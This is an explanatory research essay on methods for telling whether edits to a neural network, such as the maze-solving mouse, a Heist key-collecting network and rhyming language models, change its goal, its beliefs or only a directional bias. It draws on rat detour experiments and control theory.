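In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score over all open squares was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. The score is a probability per step, not the probability that the mouse reaches its target. If 0.695 held at every step, the mouse would walk a ten-step route directly with probability $0.695^{10}$, or about 2.6 per cent. At 0.647 per step, that probability would be about 1.3 per cent, so the small gain from editing all the channels would double the number of perfect ten-step walks.

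The 2.6 per cent figure is the chance that the mouse walks the route directly. A mouse that pauses for one step, or turns back and then recovers, may still reach the target. Suppose it is in a ten-step corridor with a dead end behind it, and that it moves forward with probability 0.695 and otherwise tries to move back. Given enough time, it will always reach the far end, and it will need about 24 steps on average. In a real maze it could also wander down side passages, so the arrival rate depends on the layout and the time limit. Measuring that rate requires running the mouse and counting how often it arrives.

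Averaging over targets hides more. Suppose half the targets score 0.95 and the other half score 0.44. The average is again 0.695. If all the routes are ten steps long, the mouse walks directly to its target about 60 per cent of the time on the easy half and almost never on the hard half, which is about 30 per cent of the time overall.

Even a mouse that usually goes the wrong way can get a high score. If it takes each of nine steps along a corridor with probability 0.98, then turns toward the target at a junction with probability 0.05, the geometric mean is 0.73. That is higher than the average for the eleven-channel edit, though the mouse takes the wrong turn 19 times in 20. Probabilities at the decision square are therefore more informative than a score for the whole route.

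The score maps in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* show that it was harder to steer the mouse to squares far from the path between the start and the top right corner. Even so, the edit raised the average score above the unedited mouse's at every distance from that path. One of the researchers guessed, without calculating it, that the edit would succeed about half the time when the target was in the top left of the largest mazes and about 14 per cent of the time when it was in the bottom right.

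These failures don't count much against the edit, because the mouse also tends to ignore real cheese that is far from the top right corner. An edit that works through the mouse's ordinary cheese-seeking should have the same weakness. If the edit had drawn the mouse strongly to places where real cheese doesn't, that would have suggested a different mechanism.

The scores also come from mazes without cheese, because the team removed it to reduce noise. The scores therefore measure how well the edit competes with the old pull toward the corner, but not how well it competes with cheese the mouse can see. The evidence that an edited mouse will walk past real cheese comes from individual mazes.

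### One route to every square

These mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one route between any two squares that doesn't double back. This is why the team could define their score using a single path. It also means an experimenter can't block the mouse's route and leave another one open. A wall across the path puts the target out of reach, so a mouse that wants to get there can do no better than one that is only drifting that way.

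The mazes rule out some explanations. The walls differ from one maze to the next, so a fixed series of moves won't lead to the same location each time. Many routes also wind, so a mouse constantly pushed in one direction would get stuck at the first corner where the route turned back against that push. A region bias is harder to exclude, because the network learned during training to follow corridors. A mouse that followed corridors and, at each junction, took the branch pointing more directly at the target would reach many squares without using the target to work out a route.

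As with the block of wall earlier, the important test is whether the mouse takes a correct branch that initially leads away from the target. The 0.695 score is an average over all squares, so it combines these junctions with easier ones. Anyone with the network could score the two kinds separately and would learn more from the results.

### Where the mouse takes the cheese to be

Even if scores improved at difficult junctions, the edit could have changed a belief rather than a goal. When the team first published their results online, a reader asked why they considered channel 55 part of the mouse's motivation when it might simply encode where the mouse believes the cheese is. Moving the cheese would most obviously change that belief.

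The researchers gave two replies. The first was that the channels that track the cheese don't all have the same effect. Editing channel 88 worked much like editing channel 55, but channel 42 seemed to matter only in certain parts of the maze. They suggested that each channel triggers its own cheese-seeking computation under slightly different conditions, which would make it more than a record of location. The second was that any motivation must eventually reduce to mechanical steps that don't look like motivation. On this view, the mouse's motivation is whatever part of the network draws it to a place that normally contains cheese, so changing the mouse's belief about the cheese's location counts as changing its motivation.

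The second reply settles the matter with a definition that is too broad. Under that definition, falsely telling a commuter that the office had moved would also change the commuter's goals. Here, an edit counts as retargeting only if it changes the outcome being pursued. Nothing in the channel 55 experiment shows that the mouse was pursuing anything other than cheese, so the reader's interpretation is simpler.

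This network may still make no distinction between "the cheese is here" and "go here", since it never needed one in training. Watching the mouse arrive would not help much to settle this. Its training runs ended when it touched the cheese, so it never learned what to do after finding cheese or failing to find it. It also has no memory of which squares it has checked.

The distinction matters for control. The reader argued, and the researchers agreed, that false beliefs would be a poor way to steer a more intelligent system with complicated plans, because it would be hard to predict what the system would do with them.

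Another of the team's edits, the cheese vector, gives clearer evidence about beliefs. To make it, they ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at the start both times, and subtracted the no-cheese activations from the cheese activations. They subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every step as the mouse moved through the maze. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the cheese vector had a more specific effect than damaging the network.

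Subtracting the vector might have reduced the mouse's desire for cheese or hidden the cheese from it. Three observations favour hiding. In many mazes, though not all, the mouse behaved just as it did when the team removed the cheese. Adding the vector instead had almost no effect, which would make sense if the vector signals cheese at a location where the network already detects it. A vector made in one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

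The last observation is the most telling because a mouse that no longer wanted cheese would ignore it everywhere, but this mouse still went to cheese elsewhere. The edit left its goal intact but removed its ability to notice cheese in one place.

Turner later tried the same method on the other networks Langosco's group had trained, which differed in the size of the block where the cheese appeared. Before looking, he gave an 80 per cent chance that it would work on at least half of them. It worked on every network that ever went out of its way for cheese, although one case was ambiguous. In one network, however, adding the vector increased cheese-seeking in at least one maze, which the hiding account doesn't easily explain.

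### The top-right vector

The team's other vector comes closer to testing whether the corner itself can become more attractive. Turner copied an ordinary maze and added a passage to the copy that led to the extreme top right of the picture. He ran the network on both mazes, subtracted the original's activations from the copy's, and added the difference to the network's activations while the mouse was running. In several mazes where the mouse would otherwise have stopped in a dead end below the corner, it went all the way up.

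There are at least three ways to interpret this. The team hypothesizes that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner and that the vector raises it, which would strengthen a goal the mouse already had. Another reader pointed out that the two mazes differ only in whether there is a path to the extreme corner, so the vector might make the mouse believe that such a path exists, and its unchanged liking for the top right would then take it there. The vector might also simply bias the mouse toward moving up and to the right.

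The results are mixed. A vector from one maze often worked in another, but in one such transfer the mouse didn't quite reach the corner, and Turner described the effect as an influence to "go up and then right," which sounds like a lean. Another transfer suggests that the vector encodes a location. A vector made in a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a large one. In the network's input image, a small maze sits in the middle, surrounded by padding, so its top right is probably near the centre of a large maze. A mouse with a lean would have kept going past the centre.

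Subtracting the vector had almost no effect, which puzzled Turner. If the vector raised the corner's priority, subtracting it should have lowered that priority. The belief account explains this result better, because a mouse in an ordinary maze doesn't believe there is a path to the extreme corner, so the subtraction has no such belief to remove.

One maze could separate all three accounts. The maze already has an open path to the extreme corner, and the mouse is at a junction where the way up leads to the cheese and the way left winds round to the corner. Suppose the unedited mouse goes up with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4.

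- If the vector makes the corner a stronger goal and adds 1 to the exponent for the move that leads there, the probability of going left rises to 0.64.
- If it adds a lean of the same size toward up and right, the probability of going left falls to 0.20.
- If it only tells the mouse that there is a path to the corner, the probability should stay near 0.4, because the mouse can already see the path.

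A region bias toward the corner would also make the mouse less likely to go left, since the first step left takes it further from the corner. Distinguishing this bias from a lean would require other mazes.

The network does have directional biases of this kind. Another researcher examined its last convolutional layer, near where it chooses a move, and found channels that push the mouse in particular directions. High values in channel 121 made it go up, which usually led to the cheese in training. The researcher then set channel 121 to zero and tested 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up is seldom useful. The mouse found the cheese in 52 per cent of the mazes, compared with 40 per cent before the edit. The edit only removed a push upward, but the higher success rate alone could make it look as if the mouse had become keener on cheese.

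### A network that collects keys

The maze network has only one kind of object to pursue, so it is hard to tell whether a change in where it goes reflects a change in its goal. Another researcher studied a smaller network, with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen, trained on a game with several objects called Heist. The player collects a blue, a green and a red key, opens the matching locks in that order, and then reaches a gem. The network played the game almost perfectly.

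For the main test, the researcher built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The unedited network went for the blue key first in 93 per cent of runs, although the key opened nothing and the player could have gone straight to the gem. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one of the later layers made the network go for the green key first in 94 per cent of runs. The edited network could still navigate the maze, and it seldom failed to collect anything.

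The researcher varied where each object lay within its arm, but that doesn't rule out a bias toward the arm with the green key. Ruling that out would require runs in which the green key moves from one arm to another.

Even if the edited network was pursuing the green key, its goal may not have changed. The researcher noticed that activations rise each time the player collects an object, so adding a positive number would imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. If so, the offset is a belief edit, because it makes the network act as if it had already collected the blue key. We could check by letting the run continue. The network should move on to the red key and the gem if this account is right, but go back for the blue key if the edit only put the green key first. The account is incomplete, because subtracting 5.8 made the red key the first target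 in 52 per cent of runs, and the researcher could not fully explain why.

A different edit to the same network produced a region bias. The researcher set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross, leaving the maze unchanged, and the player went to the fourth arm every time. It still avoided the other three when the researcher shuffled the objects. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. If the blue key had always been in one of those three arms and the green key in the fourth, the edit would have looked like a switch from blue to green. Any experiment of this kind can include shuffling the objects as a precaution, and it takes little effort.

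### Numbers outside the normal range

The Heist researcher also warned that many edits relied on unnatural values. In a separate test, changing one position in one channel could redirect the player, but most successful changes needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of what the network normally produces. Such an edit shows how the later layers can respond to an extreme value, but may not show how the network chooses a target without intervention.

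The same concern applies to channel 55, where the edit used a value of 5.5 but cheese normally produces about 0.6. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many common editing methods push activations outside their natural range, which can be harmless or can mislead the researcher, depending on how the rest of the network responds. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), which tests ways to detect the misleading cases, cites earlier work in which an edit produced the expected behaviour through a normally dormant pathway. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

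For the maze network, the resampling test is the best protection against artefacts from out-of-range values. It used values from real mazes, so each channel stayed within its normal range, even if the combination of channels was unusual. The +1.0 edit to eleven channels is also much closer to normal than the +5.5 edit to one channel, and it scored higher. The mouse's response to the cheese channels is therefore probably not an artefact of one very large value.

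But an edit that keeps activations within their normal range doesn't necessarily change a goal. Zero was within the normal range for the Heist network, yet setting activations to zero gave the network a region bias.

### What to compare the edit with

An edited network's score means little without the unedited network's score for comparison. The mouse already tends to go up and to the right, so it will often pass near a target on that path whatever the edit does. The team knew that the edit had raised the score because they had calculated the same score for the unedited mouse, square by square.

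The next comparison is with a random edit of the same size, because almost any large disturbance will change behaviour, and some changes will happen to favour the intended target. For the channel 55 edit, a fair match would be to set one activation to +5.5 in a channel that doesn't track the cheese. Another would be to make the edit at a random position in channel 55 and check that the mouse becomes no more likely to reach the original target.

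Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, show why both comparisons are necessary. They trained a small network to reach a goal by either of two routes, then tried to make it prefer the upper one. The network took the upper route with probability 0.43 without an edit, 0.45 with a random vector, and 0.41 with a standard steering vector, made by comparing upper-route runs with lower-route runs. Further training raised the probability to 0.86.

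The standard vector failed because the network has no memory. At the fork, its input is the same whichever route the mouse then takes, so its activations are the same and their difference is zero. The activations differ only on the squares after the fork. The vector therefore records where the mouse has already gone, and adding it at the fork doesn't affect the choice of route. The cheese vector avoids this problem because it compares two mazes that look different before the mouse moves.

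Poupart and colleagues built a better vector by calculating, for each move in a set of runs, which change in the activations would make that move more likely. They then averaged these changes, giving more weight to moves that led to the preferred route. Adding this vector raised the probability of the upper route to 0.82 and made the network's paths only slightly longer. But both routes lead to the same goal, so the vector changed the network's plan at most, and a push upward at the fork would be enough to produce this result.

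The third comparison sets a ceiling. Mini's team left the network alone, put real cheese on each target square, and calculated the score again. Moving the cheese worked better than any of their edits, and they concluded that the network must have other cheese-seeking mechanisms besides the eleven channels. We can express an edit's success as a share of the possible improvement:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P_{\text{edit}} - P_{\text{no edit}}}{P_{\text{moved cheese}} - P_{\text{no edit}}}$$

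If a square's score were 0.5 without the edit, 0.7 with it and 0.8 with the cheese moved there, the edit would have two thirds of the effect of moving the cheese. This fraction is best calculated separately for each square, because an average can combine complete success near the corner with complete failure elsewhere.

The ceiling has a less obvious limitation, which is that moving the cheese changes where the mouse sees it but not the mouse's goal. An edit that matched the ceiling on every square would perfectly imitate moved cheese, which is what we should expect from a belief edit. The right ceiling for a goal edit is a network trained to pursue the new target.

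*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* includes a comparison of this kind. The agent is a network with about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a game of survival and tool-making. The researcher first trained probes to read the agent's current goal from its activations. The probes were accurate, but probes that saw only the agent's input did just as well, so this accuracy was no evidence that the agent represented a goal internally. Using the probes' weights as steering vectors also didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

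Copying weights was more successful. The researcher trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as killing cows or gathering coal, and then moved some of the changed weights back into the original. Moving between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1 per cent of the total, was enough for the original to earn as much of the new reward as the retrained copy. Yet the researcher described the result as "goal-conditioned reflexes," because the copied weights seemed to strengthen immediate responses, such as mining coal when it was in view, and there was no sign that the agent was planning how to get more.

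## Testing for new routes when the way is blocked

The mazes in Mini's experiment had no loops, so nobody could block the edited mouse's route to see whether it would find another. A detour test needs a maze with at least two routes to the target. The experimenter blocks the direct route and watches whether the system takes the other, which should at first lead away from the target. Psychologists have run such tests on rats for about a century, and their work shows most of the mistakes that someone testing a network could make.

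### Running a detour test

The experimenter should choose the layouts before making the edit. If the edited mouse is supposed to want the top right corner, the only open route there should start by going down or left, and continue that way long enough that a mouse that only leans up and to the right is unlikely to drift through. As the earlier wall example showed, one such completed detour can favour a goal over a bias by tens of thousands to one. It also helps to run simple simulated mice through the layouts: one that leans up and to the right, one that always shortens its straight-line distance to the corner, and one that follows walls. The set of layouts is ready when each of these mice fails at least one layout that a mouse heading for the corner would complete.

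The experimenter then makes the edit, sees which route the mouse takes, and blocks that route. This order matters most when the edit is further training, because a network trained on the blocked layouts may have learned the detour as a habit. An activation edit involves no training, but researchers usually tune its strength on a few mazes, and those mazes shouldn't be in the test.

The next step is to start the mouse from a different square. A fixed series of turns will usually fail from there. Some biases will fail too. For example, a bias toward moving up and right won't help a mouse that starts above and to the right of its target, because it has to go down and left.

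Finally, the experimenter compares the mouse's path with the shortest open route. Suppose that route takes 12 steps and the mouse takes 16, of which 14 shorten the remaining route and 2 lengthen it. The mouse took a third more steps than necessary, and 87.5 per cent of its moves were correct. The percentage of correct moves is useful even when the mouse never reaches the target. As with the path scores for the edited mouse, it is most informative at squares where the correct move leads away from the target.

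### Rats and blocked paths

In 1929, Hsiao ran one of the earliest and best-designed experiments, training rats in a maze with a short, a medium and a long path to a food box. The short and medium paths shared a stretch further on. During training, Hsiao closed the entrance to one path at a time, and the rats learned to take the shortest open path. For the test, he blocked the shared stretch instead, closing both paths. *Spatial inference without a cognitive map* (Bouchekioua, Blaisdell and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the rats ran down the short path, met the block, went back and overwhelmingly chose the long path. A rat with only a ranking of habits would have tried the medium path next.

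Tolman and Honzik repeated the result with more rats in 1930, and Tolman later took it as evidence that rats form a "cognitive map" of their surroundings. Bouchekioua and colleagues argue that a chain of learned associations could produce the same choice without a map. This dispute matters less for identifying a goal, because on either account the rats chose a path by where it led.

A more famous experiment is harder to interpret. Tolman's opponents believed that a rat in a maze learns only which movements to make in response to which cues. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) admitted that Tolman's earlier definition of "expecting food" amounted to running down the trained path, which his opponents could accept under another name. Under their new definition, a rat expects food at a place if, when someone blocks its usual path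 and opens others, it takes the path that points directly there.

The researchers trained 56 rats to cross a round table, go through a walled alley, turn left, right and right again, and run along a final path to food. A 5-watt lamp behind the food was the only light in the room. After each rat had made the full run five times, the researchers blocked the alley and attached 18 straight paths to the table, ten degrees apart. Twelve were six feet long, and the other six were shorter because the room was too small. Three rats never chose a path. Of the other 53 rats, 19 (36 per cent) took path 6, which ended four inches from where the food had been. If the rats had chosen at random among the twelve long paths, about four would have taken it. Nine per cent took one of the two paths nearest the blocked alley.

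Even if we accept this result, it is weak evidence for our purpose. Path 6 led straight to where the food had been, so a rat with only a region bias toward that place would have taken it too. A rat that walked toward the lamp would also have ended up in about the right place.

Tolman and colleagues had anticipated the objection about the lamp. They replied that rats responding to the light should often have taken paths 5 and 7 as well, where the light looked much the same, but only five rats did. Critics applied the same argument to the map account. Kim (2022) explains in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* that paths 5 and 7 also led close to the food, so a rat with a map should have chosen them fairly often too. The sharp peak at path 6 is puzzling on both accounts and may have been partly luck.

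Later results make luck more plausible. Kim describes a 1947 experiment in which Gentry, Brown and Kaplan copied the maze and procedure, except that all 18 paths were the same length. None of their rats took path 6, and 37.5 per cent took one of the two paths beside the blocked alley. Tolman's group had suggested that more training would produce more shortcuts, so Gentry's group gave some rats nine extra runs, but none of those rats took path 6 either. In 1948, Gentry, Brown and Lee trained 80 rats in a harder maze until they averaged only 0.35 errors per run. When the researchers blocked the learned route, 5 per cent of the rats took the direct path to the food and 52.5 per cent took one of the two paths nearest the block, which led away from the food.

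A 1967 experiment by Young and colleagues suggests another explanation for Tolman's result. They enclosed the maze so that the rats couldn't see out, and the rats still tended to choose paths on the right, where the food had been. But the training route had two right turns and only one left turn. When the researchers added a second left turn, the preference for the right disappeared. Training may have given the rats an action bias that happened to point toward the food.

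Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, ran the experiment on 60 people in virtual reality, with a packet of crisps in place of the food. When a light hung above the goal, 20 per cent of participants took path 6, making it the most common choice. With even lighting and no landmark, only 5 per cent took it, and most participants chose paths nearer the blocked corridor. Yet when asked to point toward the crisps, the two groups were about equally accurate, with average errors of 33.4 degrees with the light and 32.4 degrees without it. Random pointing would give an average error of 90 degrees.

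The participants without the light therefore knew roughly where the crisps were, and they had the goal, because the experimenters had told them to find the packet. They may have thought that a corridor near the familiar one would lead round the blockage. So a shortcut test can miss a goal that we know is there.

The wider evidence on shortcuts is mixed. In *Cognitive maps and spatial inference in animals*, Dudchenko and Grieves (2013) gave eight rats 110 training runs through four connected enclosures and then blocked the route, but the rats didn't choose the new shortcut. In a later experiment, only rats that had already explored the shortcut without a reward took it. Bennett (1996) argued in *Do animals have cognitive maps?* that simpler explanations could account for every shortcut reported by then. The evidence from fruit bats is more promising. In *Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive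 maps*, Miller (2021) discusses a study that tracked bats from their first flight and found that they took new shortcuts both inside and outside their home ranges.

One of the simpler explanations is path integration, in which an animal keeps a running record of its distance and direction from a place. This lets the animal head straight back without a map, but a direction alone won't get it round a wall. A detour that leads away from the target is therefore a more useful test of an edit than a shortcut straight towards it.

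### The same place, the same turn or the same direction

Changing where an animal starts is supposed to distinguish a learned movement from a tendency to go to a place. In another 1946 experiment, Tolman and his colleagues started rats from two opposite arms of a plus-shaped maze. One group always found food in the same place, so they had to turn left from one start and right from the other. The other group always found it by making the same turn, which took them to a different place from each start. Every rat in the place group learned the task within eight trials, according to *An Application of Geometric Principles to the Place-Versus-Response Issue* (Williams, 1974). Only three of the eight rats in the turning group learned it within 72 trials, according to *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats* (Whyte, 2009).

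However, the place group had an easier solution, because a rat from either start could reach food at the end of the east arm by going east at the junction. In 1949, Blodgett and colleagues separated place from direction by moving the whole maze sideways in the room, so that the same place lay to the east from one position and to the west from the other. Rats that had to go to the same place now made more errors than any other group. Skinner and colleagues confirmed the difficulty in 2003, but they also found that rats learned the place quickly if the researchers rotated the maze instead of sliding it. The rats may have failed in the sliding version because the two starting points looked too alike.

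An edited network could pass Tolman's version in the same way. A mouse with a bias to the right will reach a target on the right from both the top and the bottom of the maze, taking different turns each time. At least one start should therefore be to the right of the target, where the bias would lead the mouse away from it.

The amount of training also matters. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, describes a version in which rats always start from the same arm during training and then start once from the opposite arm. Most rats go to the place where they found food if they have had little training, but after a lot of training most repeat the turn they learned and end up in the wrong arm. In one such experiment, described by Whyte, the majority changed from going to the place to repeating the turn between the 28th and 56th training trials. Goodman also reports that rats are more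 likely to repeat the turn when they are stressed or lack landmarks.

By 1957, Frank Restle had concluded that rats use whatever cues are available and are not naturally either place learners or turn learners. Anyone who edits a network by further training should therefore test several versions saved during that training, because an early version may find new routes that a later one doesn't.

### Disturbing the supposed target

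The control theorist William Powers proposed a related method, the test for the controlled variable. It starts from the kind of loop that Powers (1993) draws in *The Dispute Over Control Theory*. A system senses some quantity, compares it with a reference value and acts on the difference. Its action changes the quantity, and so do disturbances from outside. In the simplest case,

$$q = o + d \quad\text{and}\quad o = G(r - q), \quad\text{so}\quad q = \frac{G r + d}{1 + G}.$$

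Here $q$ is the quantity, $o$ is the effect of the system's output, $d$ is the disturbance, $r$ is the reference value, and $G$ is how strongly the system responds to a difference between $q$ and $r$. Suppose opening a window would cool a room by 10 degrees if the heating didn't respond. With $G = 9$, the heating cancels nine tenths of the disturbance, and the room cools by only 1 degree.

The tester guesses which quantity the system controls, predicts how much a disturbance would change it if the system did nothing, and applies the disturbance. If the quantity changes by the predicted amount, the guess is wrong. If it changes much less, the tester checks that the system's own actions made the difference and then tries rival guesses. The best guess is the quantity the system protects most consistently.

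The edited mouse might be responding to the length of the open route to the corner, the straight-line distance to it, or something else. Closing a gap near the corner may add ten steps to the route without changing the straight-line distance. If the mouse then heads for another gap, it is responding to the length of the route. A mouse with a region bias would behave as before, because nothing it responds to has changed.

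Another pair of candidates is the corner of the maze and a fixed position in the picture that the network receives. If these are the same place in one maze, they are different places in a maze of another size, as they were when Turner moved a top-right vector from a small maze to a large one.

Researchers have used the same idea on rats that learned to swim to a hidden platform in a round pool. As Whyte describes, Hamilton and colleagues moved the pool to a new position in the room and took the platform away. The rats swam in the direction that had worked in training and searched at the right distance from the pool wall, rather than swimming to the platform's old position in the room. Someone who had watched only the training would probably have said the rats were heading for a spot in the room.

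The tester can also disturb the system's actions. *The Study of Living Control Systems* treats an animal's nervous system as the controller and its muscles as part of the environment. By that definition, an experimenter who overrides every fifth move the mouse makes is disturbing the environment, and can see whether the mouse compensates.

Passing Powers's test shows less than completing a detour does. A thermostat passes although it can do only one thing, and on open ground a mouse that leans to the right recovers from a push to the left. The test is better at identifying the target than at showing how many ways the system can reach it.

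### A language model in a grid world

Raghu Arghal and colleagues ran many of these checks on the language model GPT-OSS-20B. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they gave the model a text picture of a grid with walls, a start and a goal, and asked for one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. The main measure, the share of moves that lay on a shortest route, fell from 100 per cent in open grids to 66.6 per cent in the most maze-like.

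They then mirrored the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, flipped them along a diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. Each change keeps the shortest route the same length. They found no significant difference in performance across 300 pairs of grids, and concluded that the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of particular layouts.

This comparison could miss a simple lean toward one side. If the goal was left of the start as often as right of it, a lean to the right would help in about half the original grids and about half the mirrored ones, so the two averages would match. A more sensitive test would sort the grids by the goal's direction and compare the model's accuracy in each group. This sorting would be essential after an edit that might have introduced a lean.

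#### The key and the door

Another set of grids contained a key. In the first version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the model had to fetch the key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were right. Fetching a key can mean moving away from the goal, so this is a kind of detour. But a model that simply moved towards keys would fetch it too.

Arghal and colleagues separated these explanations by removing the door, which left the key in place but useless. A system that fetches the key as a means should then ignore it, while a system attracted to keys should still go for it. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, so it mostly treated the key as a means. Yet 75 per cent of its wrong moves went toward the key, which suggests some attraction as well. Some wrong moves would head that way even if the square were empty, so the same grid without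 the key would be a useful comparison. The Heist network, by contrast, nearly always went for a useless key first.

In a third version, the grid had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same grid without a key.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. A false belief could also explain some of the pick-ups, because the instructions described how keys open doors and said the model had to pick up the key before opening one. Replacing the key with a meaningless symbol, or deleting those instructions, would help show which explanation is right.

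#### The grid as the model represents it

The researchers also judged the model's moves against the map they had decoded from its activations. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Without that map, an observer could have taken these moves as evidence that the model wasn't pursuing the goal.

The figure was 88.4 per cent in grids with few walls but only 37.4 per cent in the most maze-like ones, where detours matter most. The decoded maps also recorded walls poorly. The model evidently used information that the probes missed, because between 61 and 87 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, depending on its size. A decoded map can explain some of the model's mistakes, but a move that looks wrong on the map isn't necessarily a mistake.

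The team also tried changing what the model represented by running it on a second grid, with the start or the goal moved, and copying activations from that run into the first. Copying them at a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but copying them at all layers always did. In a control where both grids called for the same move, the copying left the choice unchanged all 144 times, so it didn't simply disrupt the model.

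Copying every layer's activations for the text of the grid is close to showing the model the other grid, so this report calls it a belief edit. The result also shows that a probe can read a goal's position from one layer even when changing that layer doesn't affect the model's actions. Researchers have had more success redirecting routes in networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

#### Running the same tests after an edit

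Apart from these patching trials, Arghal and colleagues tested an unedited model, so their results don't show how an edit to a goal differs from an edit to a bias. But someone who edits the model can run the same grids before and after. If the edit has given the model a new goal square, the model should fetch the key when a door blocks the way to that square and mostly leave it alone when there is no door. If the edit has only made keys more attractive, the model should pick up more keys in both cases. The unedited model's 17 per cent is the baseline for comparison.

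### Passing or failing for the wrong reason

Success on a new route can be misleading if the animal could have reached the goal by repeating an old movement. Bouchekioua and colleagues describe an experiment by Singer and colleagues in which rats learned to find food in a central box and in a box on one side, while the box on the other side was empty. The researchers then closed the usual side paths and opened new ones leading directly from the central box to each side box. Fifteen of 20 rats took the new path to the food, a result expected by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. But a rat trained to turn right for food also had to turn right in the test, so it could succeed by repeating the old turn.

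A low p-value doesn't protect against this mistake, because the rats did favour the correct path. Experimenters can avoid it by working out what each rival explanation predicts for the layout and discarding any success that a rival also predicts. For Singer's rats, that would have meant a test in which reaching the food required the opposite turn.

Failure can also be misleading, because a system may be pursuing the target but navigating badly. Arghal and colleagues tried hiding parts of the grid until the model got near them, which is closer to how a rat discovers a block by running into it. GPT-OSS-20B bumped into walls and walked toward dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also headed for known dead ends. The researchers dropped this version of the test because they couldn't tell poor navigation from the lack of a goal.

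An edited network may fail a detour because it lacks the new goal or because it can't solve the detour. Testing the unedited network on the same detour with a real target can separate these explanations. Suppose the edited mouse reaches its new square in 6 of 20 detour mazes. The experimenter then puts real cheese on that square and runs the unedited mouse through the same mazes. If the unedited mouse succeeds in only 7, the mazes are too hard for this network, and the edited mouse's failures are little evidence against a new goal.

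If the unedited mouse succeeds in 18, the mazes are easy enough, but the edit may have damaged the mouse's ability to navigate. The experimenter can check by putting cheese on the square and running the edited mouse again. If it now succeeds in about 18 mazes, it can still find its way to cheese, and the edit hasn't made the empty square work as a target the way cheese does. If it still succeeds in only about 6, the edit has probably impaired its ability to navigate or to notice cheese, and a weaker edit would be worth trying before concluding anything about its goal.

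## Checking whether the steps in between are rebuilt

A detour test blocks the route but keeps the target the same. An experimenter can also change the target and see whether the steps leading up to it change. A traveller who switches from a sailing holiday to a skiing one while packing will take out the deck shoes and put in gloves. If an edit has given a system a new goal, its earlier steps should change in the same way, because they now serve a different end. If the edit has only biased the last action, the earlier steps should stay as they were.

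It isn't enough for the steps to change, because a clumsy edit will disturb them too. The new steps also have to suit the new end better than the old ones would have. If $g$ is the new end, $m_{\text{old}}$ the steps the system took before the edit, and $m_{\text{new}}$ the steps it takes afterwards, the criterion is

$$P(g \mid m_{\text{new}}) > P(g \mid m_{\text{old}}),$$

where an unedited copy of the system carries on from each set of steps. The copy has to be unedited because the edited system may push on to $g$ however badly it has prepared.

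Researchers have tried this on language models that write rhyming couplets. Others have done the opposite with a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle, changing its steps but not the end they lead to.

### From "rabbit" to "habit"

A language model writes from left to right and can't revise what it has written. If it doesn't plan a rhyme before reaching the end of a line, there may be no rhyming word that makes sense there. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme early. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activations representing "rabbit" were already present at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the line became "His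 hunger was a powerful habit".

If the edit had only made "rabbit" less likely as the last word, the result should have been something like "His hunger was like a starving habit". Instead, the simile disappeared too. A simile for hunger can lead naturally to "rabbit", but it fits poorly with "habit".

Whether this counts as a goal edit depends on which goal we mean. "Rabbit" is the goal of the words that lead up to it, but it is only a means to a rhyming couplet, and "habit" rhymes with "grab it" just as well. For the couplet as a whole, then, the researchers changed the plan, not the goal. They also injected the word "green" into poems where it didn't rhyme, and the model could still end its line with "green", so in those cases the edit overrode the goal of rhyming.

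These were a few persuasive examples from a model whose internals outsiders can't inspect. Maar and colleagues wanted a test anyone could run on many models.

### Steering a rhyme from one token

They used 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, all with public weights and each with between 1 and 32 billion of them. Most came in two versions, one with extra training to follow instructions and one without. The team chose ten groups of rhyming words and had another language model write 105 first lines for each group. From each group, they used 85 lines to make steering vectors and kept 20 for testing.

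To steer a model from one rhyme to another, the researchers averaged its activations at the end of first lines with each rhyme, subtracted the old rhyme's average from the new one's, and multiplied the result by 1.5. They added this vector at a single token (a word or piece of a word), either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. The edit did not touch the positions where the model wrote the second line, so it could influence those words only because the model uses information from earlier positions as it writes.

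In most models, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines ended in the correct one. Steering worked much less well in the versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B without instruction training, which were two of the weakest models at rhyming.

Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. Gemma 2 9B followed a first line ending in "reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When the team steered it toward words like "rain", its preferred ending became "enduring sun and rain". The words "sun and" lead naturally to "rain" but not to "trick".

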